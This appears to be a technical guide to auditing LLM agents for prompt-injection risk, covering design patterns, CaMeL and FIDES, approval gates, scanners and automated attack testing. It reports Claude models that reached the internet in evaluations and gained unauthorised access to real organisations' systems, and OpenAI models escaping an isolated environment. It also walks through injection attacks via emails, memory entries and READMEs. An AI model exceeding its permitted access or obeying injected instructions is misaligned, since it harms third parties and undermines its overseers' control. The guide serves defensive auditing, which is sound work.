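An agent still fails the audit if the organisation accepts the risk. Acceptance makes sense when the worst outcome is minor, such as a leak of the staff lunch list, or when a redesign is on its way and the business can't wait. The record should state the worst outcome and why the other remedies were unsuitable. Its owner should be someone who answers for the data at risk, since the team that built the agent has an interest in keeping it running. The expiry date is more likely to work if the agent's credentials expire on the same day. If nobody will sign the record, the organisation should retire the agent.

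### Three remedies for a customer-support agent

The retailer's support agent reads inbound email (A), searches customer records (B) and sends replies (C). Even after the retailer removes the web tool and stops drafts from loading images, a stranger can still email the agent and try to get another customer's address.

#### Narrowing the records

The retailer could let the agent open only the record and emails of a customer who has logged in. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest much the same for a furniture retailer's chatbot. The chatbot could ask for the customer's credentials before acting, or the system could block access to anyone else's data for the whole session. An attacker who hijacks the agent then gets only their own record. The sender's address can't replace the login, because senders can forge it.

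Customers who hadn't logged in would receive a link instead of an answer. The agent also couldn't answer someone's questions about a gift that another person had ordered, so those emails would go to staff.

#### Splitting the agent

The retailer could have one model, with no tools, read each email and choose a category from a fixed list, such as "order status", "return" or "other". A second agent, which never sees the email, would look up the order and fill in a standard reply. An instruction hidden in the email could then do little more than cause the first model to choose the wrong category.

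The split doesn't prevent the theft by itself. If the first model also passes on an order number, an attacker can supply somebody else's and the second agent will look it up, so the retailer still needs the login check. With the split, the retailer would also lose much of the benefit of a language model, because a customer who asks whether a new hinge fits an old wardrobe would end up under "other" and wait for a person.

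#### Adding a gate

The retailer could leave the agent's access unchanged and have an employee approve each reply. The agent could still draft an answer to any question. But if it handles 400 emails a day and each draft takes 45 seconds to check, the reviewer needs five hours a day, and emails that arrive at night wait until morning. The reviewer also has to notice when an address in the draft belongs to someone other than the person who wrote in, which isn't obvious from the draft alone.

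For this agent, limiting which records it can open is the best of the three remedies, because it stops the theft and keeps the agent mostly useful. The retailer could then add a gate for people who haven't logged in. An employee would confirm who is writing before the agent opens a record, then check the reply. If 320 of the 400 emails come from logged-in customers, the employee has 80 drafts to check, which takes an hour, plus the time needed to confirm identities.

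### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include researchers at ETH Zurich, Google and IBM, require that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text can't trigger any action with harmful side effects. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current class of language models. Their six patterns therefore restrict what an agent can do:

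| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Get the wrong action chosen from the list, by influencing the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads untrusted text | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the body of an email |
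| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer for that document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another reads untrusted text without tools and returns values the planner can't see | Change those values |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before any untrusted text arrives | Change the data the program handles |
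| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the deletion |

How much capability an agent loses in a redesign depends on its task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little under plan-then-execute, because it rarely needs to choose its actions based on what a stranger wrote. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because it can no longer look at the results, decide that they don't answer the question and try another query. These judgements come from case studies that didn't measure completion rates.

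Several of the patterns assume that the user is trustworthy and only the documents are suspect. That assumption doesn't hold for the support agent, because its requests come from strangers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore use the action selector and context minimisation for their customer-service chatbot. The retailer's fixed list of email categories is a version of the action selector.

### How CaMeL separates control from data

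CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, develops the code-then-execute pattern furthest. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who wants the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the last email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder.
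2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it where the privileged model can't read it.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter accepts only something in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, so it is untrusted.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks a policy. If the recipient is already on a trusted list, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the user has to approve it.

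The program fixes which tools the agent may call and in what order. An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step that forwards the inbox, because the model that writes the program is never given the email.

In the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, an attacker can still tamper with the data by making the quarantined model return a false address. Willison acknowledges this gap. CaMeL addresses it by tracking where each value came from and checking the policy before each tool call.

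CaMeL's policies greatly affect both its security and its usefulness. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which favours a competing system, reports repeat tests of CaMeL. With policy checking turned off, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded against an agent using the model MiMo-v2.5. With it turned on, every attack failed, but the agent became far less useful.

Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, which the CaMeL paper lists as a limitation. The paper also warns of user fatigue. If the policies are too strict, users face frequent approval requests, and the design starts to rely on their attention to each request, which it was meant to avoid.

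CaMeL also needs a trusted request that it can turn into a program. In the same repeat tests, two attacks got around the separation when policies were off and the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The support agent has a similar problem because each email contains both the request and the untrusted text. The retailer would have to write the trusted request itself, such as "answer this customer using their own order record", and would still need the login check to establish whose record that is.

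### What CaMeL costs and who uses it

In published results, CaMeL appears to reduce task completion only modestly. It completed 77% of tasks in AgentDojo, a test of agents under injection attacks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) repeat these figures from the original paper in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*.

Later tests found a larger loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark but completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw, a rival system, completed 59. Its developers had to adapt CaMeL's published code for the comparison, so CaMeL's result may partly reflect the adaptation.

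*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It tested five models on 112 tasks in which a main agent delegates work to four specialists. Applying CaMeL to each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Ilia Shumailov co-wrote both this paper and the CaMeL paper, so a bias against CaMeL is unlikely. The tests used no security policies, so the loss came from the separation itself, and policies could increase it.

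Much of the difficulty arises because the privileged model has to plan before it sees any tool output. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of every tool's output format so that the model could write code to handle it. The agent also can't change its plan when a search returns something unexpected. Stronger models cope better, so the difficulty may keep shrinking.

CaMeL also needs more computing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer and reports an overhead of 1.88 times the text processed by an undefended agent. The overhead was 29.6 times for a design based on FIDES, a related system from Microsoft, because the planner had to reread the full history at every step.

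Mainstream products had not adopted CaMeL by spring 2026. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security vendor Sophos, McKerchar reports that no production-grade version existed and that Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI used neither CaMeL nor the dual LLM pattern.

Microsoft has released something close to it, called FIDES. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, its software for building agents. FIDES labels each piece of content by whether it is trusted and how confidential it is, and the labels follow the content through later tool calls. Before a tool runs, ordinary software compares the labels with what that tool may accept.

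In Microsoft's example, an agent reads a public bug report that contains a hidden instruction to publish a file of passwords. Even if the model obeys and opens the file, the file's "private" label prevents the agent from posting a public comment, and the run stays private from then on. The same restriction could prevent a support agent from replying to customers, so its developer would have to define which customer may receive which data.

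FIDES is experimental, and developers have to turn it on. If a developer forgets to label a data source, FIDES treats its content as trusted and public, the opposite of what an auditor should assume. Developers can also set FIDES to request approval for an action instead of blocking it. That makes the agent more useful, but the protection then depends on whoever answers the request.

#### When several agents use CaMeL

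Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a group of them. In their demonstration, a main agent gets information about job applicants from a database agent, summarises it and includes the summary in a request to a notification agent. The main agent safely handles the summary as data, but the notification agent treats the whole request as a trusted instruction. An injection in the database then makes the notification agent email the applicants' details to an outsider.

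They prove that, under mild assumptions about what users may ask for, any hierarchy of two or more agents has this weakness if even one tool returns untrusted text. Their remedy gives each request separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across their five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the separate channels. The extra channel lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

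Ordinary agents that exchange free text have neither CaMeL's protection nor separate channels, so an organisation that splits an agent in two should check what passes between the halves before treating the split as a fix.

### Restriction or containment

Published guidance differs on how much organisations should restrict an agent that needs untrusted input, sensitive access and outward action. Meta calls for at least supervision when an agent combines all three in one session, and prefers ordinary software limits and human approval as ways to satisfy its rule. A note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also rules out releasing such an agent without compensating controls.

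Rittenhouse and Johnson, of Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, focus on individual actions. Help Net Security reports that they would deny tool calls by default and send every high-impact action to a person, whatever the system's confidence score. Low-impact actions with high confidence scores could run unattended. An injected instruction might also raise the confidence score, so an organisation should have ordinary software decide which actions count as low-impact.

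The Frontier Model Forum leaves more to each organisation's judgement. It says a ban on combining untrusted input, sensitive access and outward action may suit higher-risk uses, and asks organisations to weigh the protection against the lost usefulness. It recommends confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions, but considers reviewing every output impractical when many agents work in parallel.

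McKerchar is the most sceptical about restricting agents. He argues that the capabilities people want from agents push them into the lethal trifecta, and that pilot projects fail when agents are too constrained. He would assume that attackers will take control of the model, and would contain the damage from outside it. His measures include sandboxes, limits on network traffic, monitoring of the machines agents run on, and keeping credentials away from the agent. Sophos sells monitoring software of this kind, so it benefits from his advice.

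In practice, the two approaches overlap. One of McKerchar's measures is a "sealed" tool, where a separate program holds the credential and makes the request in a fixed format. The agent can choose the tool and fill in its inputs but can't change the destination, which narrows the channel. He also accepts that comprehensive limits on outgoing traffic could remove the trifecta altogether, but they would require a lot of maintenance and greatly reduce flexibility.

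They differ when an attacker misuses something the agent is supposed to do. A sandbox wouldn't stop the support agent from emailing a customer's address to a stranger, because the agent needs both the record search and the reply tool to do its job. McKerchar acknowledges this limit of sandboxes. Containment is worth having for every agent, including those that pass the audit, because it reduces the damage an attack can do. It should count as a remedy for a failed audit only if it blocks the path the auditor found.

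Tests by Aljumaily and colleagues support putting the limit in software. They attacked two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, behind a monitor that allowed only the actions the user's task required. The models tried to carry out the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of cases, but the monitor let only 1.3% and 7.7% through. The attacks were fixed in advance, so a persistent attacker might do better.

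### How actions get past a gate

An approval gate protects only against actions that reach it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested 11 open-source agents that load skills (add-on packages of instructions and code) in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026). They confirmed 104 vulnerabilities that let a malicious skill cause harm, such as by disclosing files or running commands. Eight of the agents had configurable approval layers, which covered 89 of the vulnerabilities. With the strictest usable settings, 31 of the 89 (35%) remained exploitable.

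Wang and colleagues found two general reasons why actions ran without approval. Some actions ran through parts of the software that never checked the approval policy. In other cases, the policy didn't cover that kind of action. A more attentive reviewer would not have helped in either case, because no request would have appeared.

Wang and colleagues report that the approval layer explicitly blocked some of the other 58 vulnerabilities. But an attack can also fail because the model behaves differently on another run, so the 58 don't all show that approval works. All the tests used one model, deepseek-v4-flash, and automatic settings with no person answering requests. The study therefore measures what gates cover and can't show how well people use them.

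The remedy is to put the check where all routes to an action meet, ideally in the system that carries out the action. If the retailer's payment system refuses any refund without an approval code, the agent can't avoid the check by using a different tool or skill.

### Reviewers who approve too easily

Almost everyone who recommends approval gates also warns that people will approve requests out of habit. McKerchar expects people to start clicking through when an agent asks 50 times a day. Willison points out that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged. Neither gives a measured approval rate, so their warnings make the problem plausible but don't show how common it is.

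Aljumaily and colleagues simulated the effect, using a formula for the chance that a reviewer catches a malicious request:

h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93^k

L is the average number of legitimate requests per task, and k is the number of earlier attempts or requests from the attack. A reviewer who sees no other requests catches 90% of first attempts. With 0.6 legitimate requests per task, the reviewer catches 74% of first attempts and 55% of fifth attempts. If each decision were independent, an attacker who tries five times would have about an 89% chance of getting at least one attempt through.

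The numbers in the formula are assumptions, so the results can't predict how real reviewers behave. But even with a reviewer who never tired, a severe action got through in 92.6% of cases when the simulated gate was the only protection and the attacker controlled the model completely. The attacker could keep making requests, so even a small chance of error on each one was enough.

Aljumaily and colleagues therefore propose an approval budget, under which software refuses all requests in a session after a fixed number. This limits the attacker's chances, but by the same formula, an attacker facing a budget of two requests would still succeed about 49% of the time. Software limits should therefore rule out the worst actions before any request reaches the gate.

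The simulation also suggests that human review helps most with less serious actions taken after the agent has read untrusted text. The rules allowed these actions, but an attacker could still misuse them, for example by putting a malicious link in an email to a permitted recipient. Reviewing them cut the success rate of attacks by a fully compromised model from 23.1% to 8.7% and required 0.57 approval requests per ordinary task. Asking a person to approve severe actions added nothing when the monitor already blocked all of them.

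An organisation can test its reviewers by adding harmless requests that break a rule and counting how many the reviewers reject. The approval rate alone is a poor measure of their performance, because a reviewer who approves 99% of requests may be right if 99% are legitimate.

### Which actions merit a gate

McKerchar advises organisations to approve safe and frequent actions automatically and send rare and irreversible ones to a person. Some actions should have no approval option at all, because no legitimate task needs them. The support agent's actions could be divided like this:

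| Action | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open the logged-in customer's own record | Allow | Frequent, and the customer may see the data anyway |
| Send that customer a standard answer about an order | Allow | The text and the recipient are fixed |
| Open a record for someone who hasn't logged in | Gate | An employee has to confirm who is writing |
| Issue a refund or change a delivery address | Gate | Money or goods could go to an attacker and be hard to recover |
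| Open any other customer's record | Refuse | A reviewer could approve it by mistake |
| Add a tool or widen a permission | Gate, with the system's owner as reviewer | The change affects every later session |

The last row reflects McKerchar's view that any change to an agent's tools, credentials or network limits is itself a high-privilege action. Otherwise, an injected instruction could install a new tool and turn one successful attack into permanent access. He suggests letting the agent propose such changes but allowing only a person to put them into effect.

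If an approval gate produces more requests than people can read carefully, the organisation should handle the frequent ones with a software rule or remove the capability. Adding reviewers divides the work, but each reviewer still sees a long run of legitimate requests.

### What the reviewer must be shown

A reviewer who sees only "Send reply?" can't tell an attack from a normal answer. The approval screen should show:

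- the exact recipient, text and amount that the receiving system will get, taken from the tool call and not from the model's summary of it;
- whose data the message contains, next to the identity of the person who will receive it;
- which untrusted text the agent read before it made the request;
- the rule that triggered the gate;
- what will change, and whether anyone can undo it.

FIDES provides part of this by naming the tool and the label that caused the block. Microsoft itself calls these approvals coarse and wants better ways to explain to users why they have to decide.

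Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a careful reviewer can miss data that an attacker has encoded in characters the screen doesn't display. Software should remove or reveal these characters before it shows the draft, and keep images and links inactive. The researchers also expect reviewing an email to be little burden in a desktop application but much more of one through a voice assistant.

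An approval should apply only to the request the reviewer saw. If the recipient, text or amount changes afterward, the receiving system should refuse the action until someone approves the new version. McKerchar recommends approving requests with a passkey or another cryptographic method, so that the agent can't fake an approval or reuse an old one. He thinks a chat message with a unique code for each request is a reasonable start.

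## How does an auditor confirm that the design holds, at first and after changes?

An auditor's verdict depends on a description of the agent's tools, sources of text and credentials, and the controls around them. The description may omit the path an attacker would use, and it may be wrong a week after the auditor writes it. The auditor therefore has to compare it with the running agent by scanning the code and settings, tracing how text leads to actions during a run, or carrying out the suspected attack. The auditor has to repeat some of this work after the agent changes.

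### How a correct form can describe an unsafe agent

Suppose the retailer has limited its support agent to the records of logged-in customers, blocked outside web addresses and put an approval gate in front of refunds. The owner has filled in every field of the inventory record and believes every entry. An attacker might still get through for one of these reasons:

- Nobody declared the path. The company's email software fetches a preview of every link in an outgoing reply, so a draft can send data to an outside address although the agent has no web tool.
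- The settings differ from the documents. The network team blocked outside addresses in the test environment but never copied the rule to the live one.
- Some actions never reach the gate. The refund tool waits for approval, but the tool for correcting orders can also return money. Gaps of this kind helped malicious skills get past approval layers in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

A control can exist and still fail. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes two examples from OWASP's 2026 report on agent security. In the code editor Cursor, an attacker could tamper with the environment in which the agent ran its commands, so that a harmless command on the approved list ran the attacker's code. The list made the attack easier because Cursor approved those commands automatically. In Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, the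 agent's own output could move the boundary of its sandbox. An auditor who checked only that Cursor had a list of approved commands and Codex had a sandbox would have missed both flaws.

### Test agents with an open path to the internet

AI developers test how well their models can hack by asking them to break into fictional companies inside an environment meant to be isolated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

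According to the prompt in every case, the model had no internet access. The machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment. Neither firm knew that the machines were connected. OpenAI reports that its own models could also reach the public internet, because an environment at Irregular that was meant to be isolated was misconfigured.

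These incidents matter to an audit because the written description was wrong about outward action (C) and two organisations relied on it. They were not prompt injection, since nobody had planted instructions for the models to find. Anthropic concludes that carefully validating every internet path beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day, so the evidence had been in its records for months. The two affected organisations it had reached had not noticed the incidents either.

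Checking the configuration would not prevent every such incident. Anthropic contrasts its case with the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a check would have found the settings as intended.

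Anthropic, reporting on its own products, first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. It later acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and it has since added a deliberately misconfigured task to its tests. Checking the network is worthwhile however much the model was to blame, because a closed network path would have stopped these runs.

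eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic now blocks outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and lists verifying isolation before every evaluation among the new precautions. An auditor can do the same on a smaller scale. From the machine on which the agent runs, the auditor tries to reach an outside address by every available route, including routes that look like housekeeping, such as downloads of software packages. The refused requests go into the audit file as evidence.

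### Static scanning

Static scanning examines an agent's code and settings without running them. Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Audit*, present an open-source scanner with 57 rules. It has separate components for Python code, exposed credentials, MCP settings and excessive privileges. The code scanner looks for dangerous routes in four steps:

1. It marks the places where untrusted data may enter a function, such as the function's inputs, the model's output or a web request.
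2. It maps how the data moves through the function.
3. It looks for code that checks or cleans the data on the way.
4. It searches for a route from a marked entry to a dangerous operation, such as running a command or querying a database.

The scanner gives each finding a confidence value, which starts at 0.90 inside a function that the agent can call as a tool and at 0.55 elsewhere. If the scanner recognises a check on the data, it multiplies the value by 0.20. It suppresses any finding below 0.30 as a likely false alarm. A finding in a tool with a recognised check would therefore fall to 0.18 and be suppressed, unless another adjustment raised the value enough.

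This can hide a real flaw, because one of the checks that lower the value is isinstance(), which confirms only the input's data type. A malicious command is ordinary text, so it would pass a check for text. An auditor should read the code of any tool that combines sensitive access with outward action, even if the scanner reports nothing.

The MCP scanner helps fill in the inventory. It reads nine settings file formats and flags overly broad file access, servers from unverified sources, exposed secrets, and missing sandboxes or authentication. A separate command connects to a running MCP server, lists its tools without calling any, and checks for hidden instructions in their descriptions and for names that imitate another server's tools.

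Zhang and colleagues tested Agent Audit on 22 samples containing 42 known flaws. It found 40 of them and raised 6 false alarms. Semgrep, a general-purpose scanner, found 10 and raised no false alarms. Agent Audit took 0.87 seconds to scan about 22,000 lines of code, so a team can run it on every change and block changes that fail.

Zhang and colleagues built both the scanner and the benchmark, and the scanner did much worse in another group's test. In *AGENTLENS*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran it on Langflow, a platform for building AI applications, and on the coding agent Aider. They checked its findings by hand and confirmed none in Langflow and three in Aider. The false alarms included dummy keys in test files, which the scanner reported as exposed credentials. Lv and colleagues were promoting a competing tool, but their test used complete applications instead of short samples, which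 is closer to what an auditor faces.

A bigger limitation for an audit against the Rule of Two is that Agent Audit traces data only within a single function. The attack on the support agent runs from the email tool to the record search and then to the reply tool. No code connects the three, because the model decides during the run which tool to call next. Agent Audit can find a flaw in one tool, but it cannot establish whether the tools together let a stranger steal data.

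Other static checkers examine different properties, so an auditor has to know which one a scanner covers before accepting a clean scan as evidence. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a study of agents that get stuck in costly loops, mentions two such checkers. AgentRaft maps calls across tools to find data an agent exposes unnecessarily, and AgentProof checks the structure of an agent's workflow.

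### Graph-based auditing

In *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) record an agent's run as a graph called Agent-BOM, for "bill of materials". Some nodes stand for things that exist before the run, namely the model, prompts, tools and long-term memory. Others stand for steps of the run, such as an incoming email, the agent's goal, its reasoning, a decision, an action and the result. Directed edges connect the nodes, for example from a decision to the tool the agent selected. Nodes and edges also have security attributes, including where a text came from, how far to trust it and whether a user confirmed the action.

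The graph captures the connections between tools that a static scan misses. An auditor searches it with rules of the form:

rule = ⟨entry, backward trace, forward trace, conditions⟩

Li and colleagues wrote ten such rules, one for each risk in OWASP's list of the top ten risks for agents. Their rule for tool misuse would work like this if a stranger tricked the support agent into revealing an address:

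| Part of the rule | What the auditor looks for | In the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A tool call with dangerous inputs | A call to the reply tool with another customer's address in the text |
| Backward trace | The decision behind the call, and the text that influenced it | The stranger's email, which asks for that address |
| Forward trace | The result of the call | The mail system's confirmation that it sent the reply |
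| Conditions | Dangerous inputs, influence from untrusted text, and an outside effect beyond the original task | All three apply, so the rule reports tool misuse |

To apply the conditions, a person or another model has to judge whether the inputs are dangerous and whether the effect went beyond the task. The last condition also requires that the harm has already happened. That suits an investigation, but an audit has to find unsafe agents before an attack succeeds.

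Li and colleagues intend for analysts to write more rules in the same form, and an auditor could write one for the Rule of Two. The entry would be any outward action. The backward trace would check whether the session's context contained both untrusted text and sensitive data, and the forward trace would check whether the action went through. The remaining condition would be that neither a person nor another reliable check had approved the action. This rule would report every unsupervised session that combined the three properties, even if nobody was attacking the agent.

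Graphs are most useful for agents with memory. In one of the team's test cases, an attacker disguises a deletion command as a maintenance rule, and the agent saves it in long-term memory. In a later session, the agent retrieves the "rule", runs the command and deletes its workspace. An auditor who looked at the sessions separately would see a saved preference and a file deletion. The graph connects them through the memory entry, so the auditor can trace the deletion back to the attacker's text.

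To build the graphs, Li and colleagues wrote a plugin for OpenClaw and added recording at the points where the agent assembles its context. Other software may not allow this, especially if another company hosts it. An auditor can also easily mistake an unrecorded link for no link. The team tested the graphs on four attack scenarios that it reproduced itself, and did not count missed attacks or false alarms across a larger set. These tests show that the graph can explain an attack once the evidence is there, but not how often it would do so in an ordinary company.

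### Executed testing

A scan or a graph can suggest that a path exists. To find out whether it works, somebody has to try it. Lv and colleagues automated this with AgentLens, which works in three stages:

1. AgentLens builds a graph of the agent from its source code and settings. It marks possible weaknesses, using public vulnerability databases and a coding agent that searches the code for ten kinds of risk. It also marks the agent's existing defences, such as input checks and approval steps.
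2. It searches the graph for paths from something an attacker can influence, such as a document, to a critical operation, such as running a command. After it removes duplicates, a language model writes a test attack for each path, designed to get past the defences on the way.
3. It places the attack in a realistic task of up to five turns, runs the agent and checks whether a security violation occurs. Many operations are reachable only after earlier steps, so an attack sent by itself might never get to them.

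Lv and colleagues defined what would count as a violation before they began, and security experts reviewed the findings by hand. They tested five open-source coding agents:

| Agent | Candidate paths | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 19 | 8 | 51 minutes |
| MetaGPT | 12 | 6 | 24 minutes |
| Goose | 12 | 12 | 52 minutes |
| Cline | 16 | 8 | 38 minutes |
| Roo-Code | 11 | 10 | 35 minutes |
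| Average | 14 | 8.8 | 40 minutes |

AgentLens marked 535 components of these agents as possibly weak. These led to 70 candidate paths and 44 confirmed vulnerabilities. An auditor with only the list of 535 components would not know which ones to take seriously.

If there isn't time to test every path, AgentLens can rank them:

priority = 0.7 × severity − 0.3 × length

Severity is the sum of the weaknesses on a path, and length reflects the number of components it passes through. The formula divides each by the highest value among the agent's paths. The most severe path scores 0.40 if it is also the longest. A path with 80% of that severity and a fifth of the length scores 0.50, so it is tested first. Lv and colleagues tested all 70 paths, so they did not need the ranking. An auditor who does need it should be careful about dismissing low-ranked paths, because an attack that combines untrusted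 input, sensitive access and outward action often has to pass through several tools and can rank low as a result.

AgentLens found 11 vulnerabilities in Langflow. AgentFuzz, an earlier tool that attacks agents with automatically varied prompts, found 3, and Agent Audit found none. In Aider, AgentLens found 8, AgentFuzz found none and Agent Audit found 3. AgentFuzz sends a single prompt per attack, and none of the 30 prompts it generated for Aider reached a dangerous operation. Lv and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, though they followed AgentFuzz's evaluation method.

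#### An approval that checks the wrong thing

One of the flaws in Aider shows how running tests can reveal what a form misses. Aider asks the user to confirm before it fetches a web address, so an auditor might record an approval gate for web requests. AgentLens put an address in a project's README file and presented it as the source of some documentation. The address belonged to a cloud metadata service, an internal service from which a machine can often obtain its own credentials. Aider asked for confirmation and then sent the request. Neither the confirmation step nor the code that fetches pages checked where the address led.

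This test shows that the gate does not check the destination. It does not show that a stranger's README alone would have been enough to make Aider fetch the address, because the user's instructions also asked for the fetch.

For each of the other confirmed paths, too, an auditor has to check whether an outsider can start it and whether it leads to something sensitive. Twelve of the 44 vulnerabilities have public CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for software flaws. In at least eight of the twelve, the harmful material comes from an attacker, for instance in a README, a code comment or an MCP server's response. Others begin with the user's own request, and one involves no injected text.

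#### What AgentLens cannot establish

AgentLens needs the agent's source code, settings and prompts, and a copy of the agent to attack. A company that rents an agent on someone else's platform will rarely have all of these, but it can still test the boundary by trying a forbidden tool call.

Lv and colleagues evaluated AgentLens mainly on coding agents, and warn that other agents may have different tools and risks. Coding agents run commands and edit files, so a tester has many critical operations to target. The retailer's support agent has only a few, and its worst outcome is an ordinary-looking email. It is unclear whether AgentLens would find the path to that email.

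A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that an agent is safe. On a set of 20 publicly known flaws in OpenClaw, AgentLens found 15 and raised no false alarms. If the same rate held for a new agent, a search would miss a given flaw one time in four. The detection rate on new flaws could be lower, because the underlying model may have learned about the known ones during training. Such prior knowledge probably doesn't explain most of the result, since the same model without AgentLens found only 0, 2 and 2 of the flaws in three tries. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in the five coding agents.

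The result also varies slightly between runs. When Lv and colleagues repeated the attacks on Aider five times, they confirmed seven vulnerabilities in most runs and eight in the others. Across the five agents, AgentLens left 26 candidate paths unconfirmed. An attack on one of these paths may have failed because a control blocked it or because it was badly worded, so an auditor should keep the path open until they can trace the failure to a control outside the model.

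Running the tests is also risky, since the tester deliberately makes an agent misbehave. If the test environment can reach outside systems, a test can become a real intrusion, as the laboratories' incidents show. Before the first attack, the auditor should confirm that the environment is isolated, fill it with invented customer records and use credentials that work nowhere else.

### Choosing the checks

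| Check | What the auditor needs | Question it can answer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static scan | Code and settings | Does a tool or setting contain a known kind of flaw? | Connections the model makes between tools; live settings that differ from the files |
| Graph of a run | Detailed records | How did this text lead to this action? | Paths nobody has used yet; steps nobody recorded |
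| Executed test | A copy of the agent, and for AgentLens its code | Does this suspected path work? | Paths nobody suspected; attacks that needed better wording |

A sensible programme scans the code at every change, because a scan takes seconds. It runs attacks before the agent's first release and after any change to what the agent can read, reach or do. Recording full graphs takes more work, so an organisation might reserve this for agents that have long-term memory or exchange text with other agents.

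Whichever checks the organisation uses, a pass still has to rest on a control outside the model.

### When a pass expires

An audit applies only to the version the auditor examined. According to Help Net Security, the developer of postmark-mcp, a package that offers tools to agents through MCP, built up trust by publishing fifteen clean versions, then added a single line of code that sent data out. Researchers regard it as the first malicious MCP server found in real use. A careful audit of any of those fifteen versions would have correctly found no theft, but it would not have shown whether later versions were safe.

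The tool itself sent the data, so the attack did not depend on prompt injection. Adding a single line of code can leave a tool's name, description and inputs unchanged, so comparing those may not reveal it. Agent Audit has a rule for MCP settings that have drifted from a saved baseline, but if the settings make the computer fetch the newest version each time, the code can change while the settings stay the same.

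Some compromises end before anyone can schedule a review. In March 2026, people downloaded a backdoored release of LiteLLM nearly 47,000 times in the three hours it was available. A quarterly audit would probably have missed it. Many agent frameworks use LiteLLM to connect to models, and a company might not have known that its own agents depended on it.

A check can quickly go out of date. Of the 53 agent projects OWASP tracks, seven publish updates at least daily, and the fastest averaged one every eight hours, or about 90 in a month. Running AgentLens on each of that project's releases, at 40 minutes a run, would take two hours of computing a day. Finding people to review the results would be harder. The other 46 projects release less often, and a company need not install every release.

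An organisation can therefore pin its tools, which means installing only the exact version the auditor examined and checking its digital fingerprint. Pinning would have kept out the malicious postmark-mcp release and the backdoored LiteLLM. But it also delays security fixes, and agent software needs many. OWASP counted 57 security advisories for the workflow platform n8n and 22 for Claude Code. A reasonable compromise is to hold ordinary updates until someone has examined them and to put urgent fixes through a faster review.

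#### Changes that call for a new check

AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* explains from a cloud provider's point of view why evaluation should be continuing work, "not a one-time gate". Updates can alter a model's behaviour, teams revise their prompts, and new tools and data sources extend what an agent can do. For an audit against the Rule of Two, each kind of change calls for a different check:

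| Change | What it may affect | What the auditor repeats |
|---|---|---|
| New tool, MCP server or software version | Any of the three properties | Read the changed code, label the tool and scan it |
| Wider permissions or a new credential | Sensitive access (B) and outward action (C) | Request a record and an action outside the intended limits |
| New source of text, or new sharing settings | Untrusted input (A) | Check who can write to the source |
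| New memory, or a link to another agent | Where a session ends | Combine the labels and trace text from one session or agent to the next |
| New model or prompt | How often attacks succeed; any tools built into the model's service | List the tools again and rerun the attacks |
| New owner | Whose credentials the agent uses; who accepted its risks | Compare the permissions and have the new owner sign any acceptance |
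| Looser approval settings | Supervision | Make a test call without approval |

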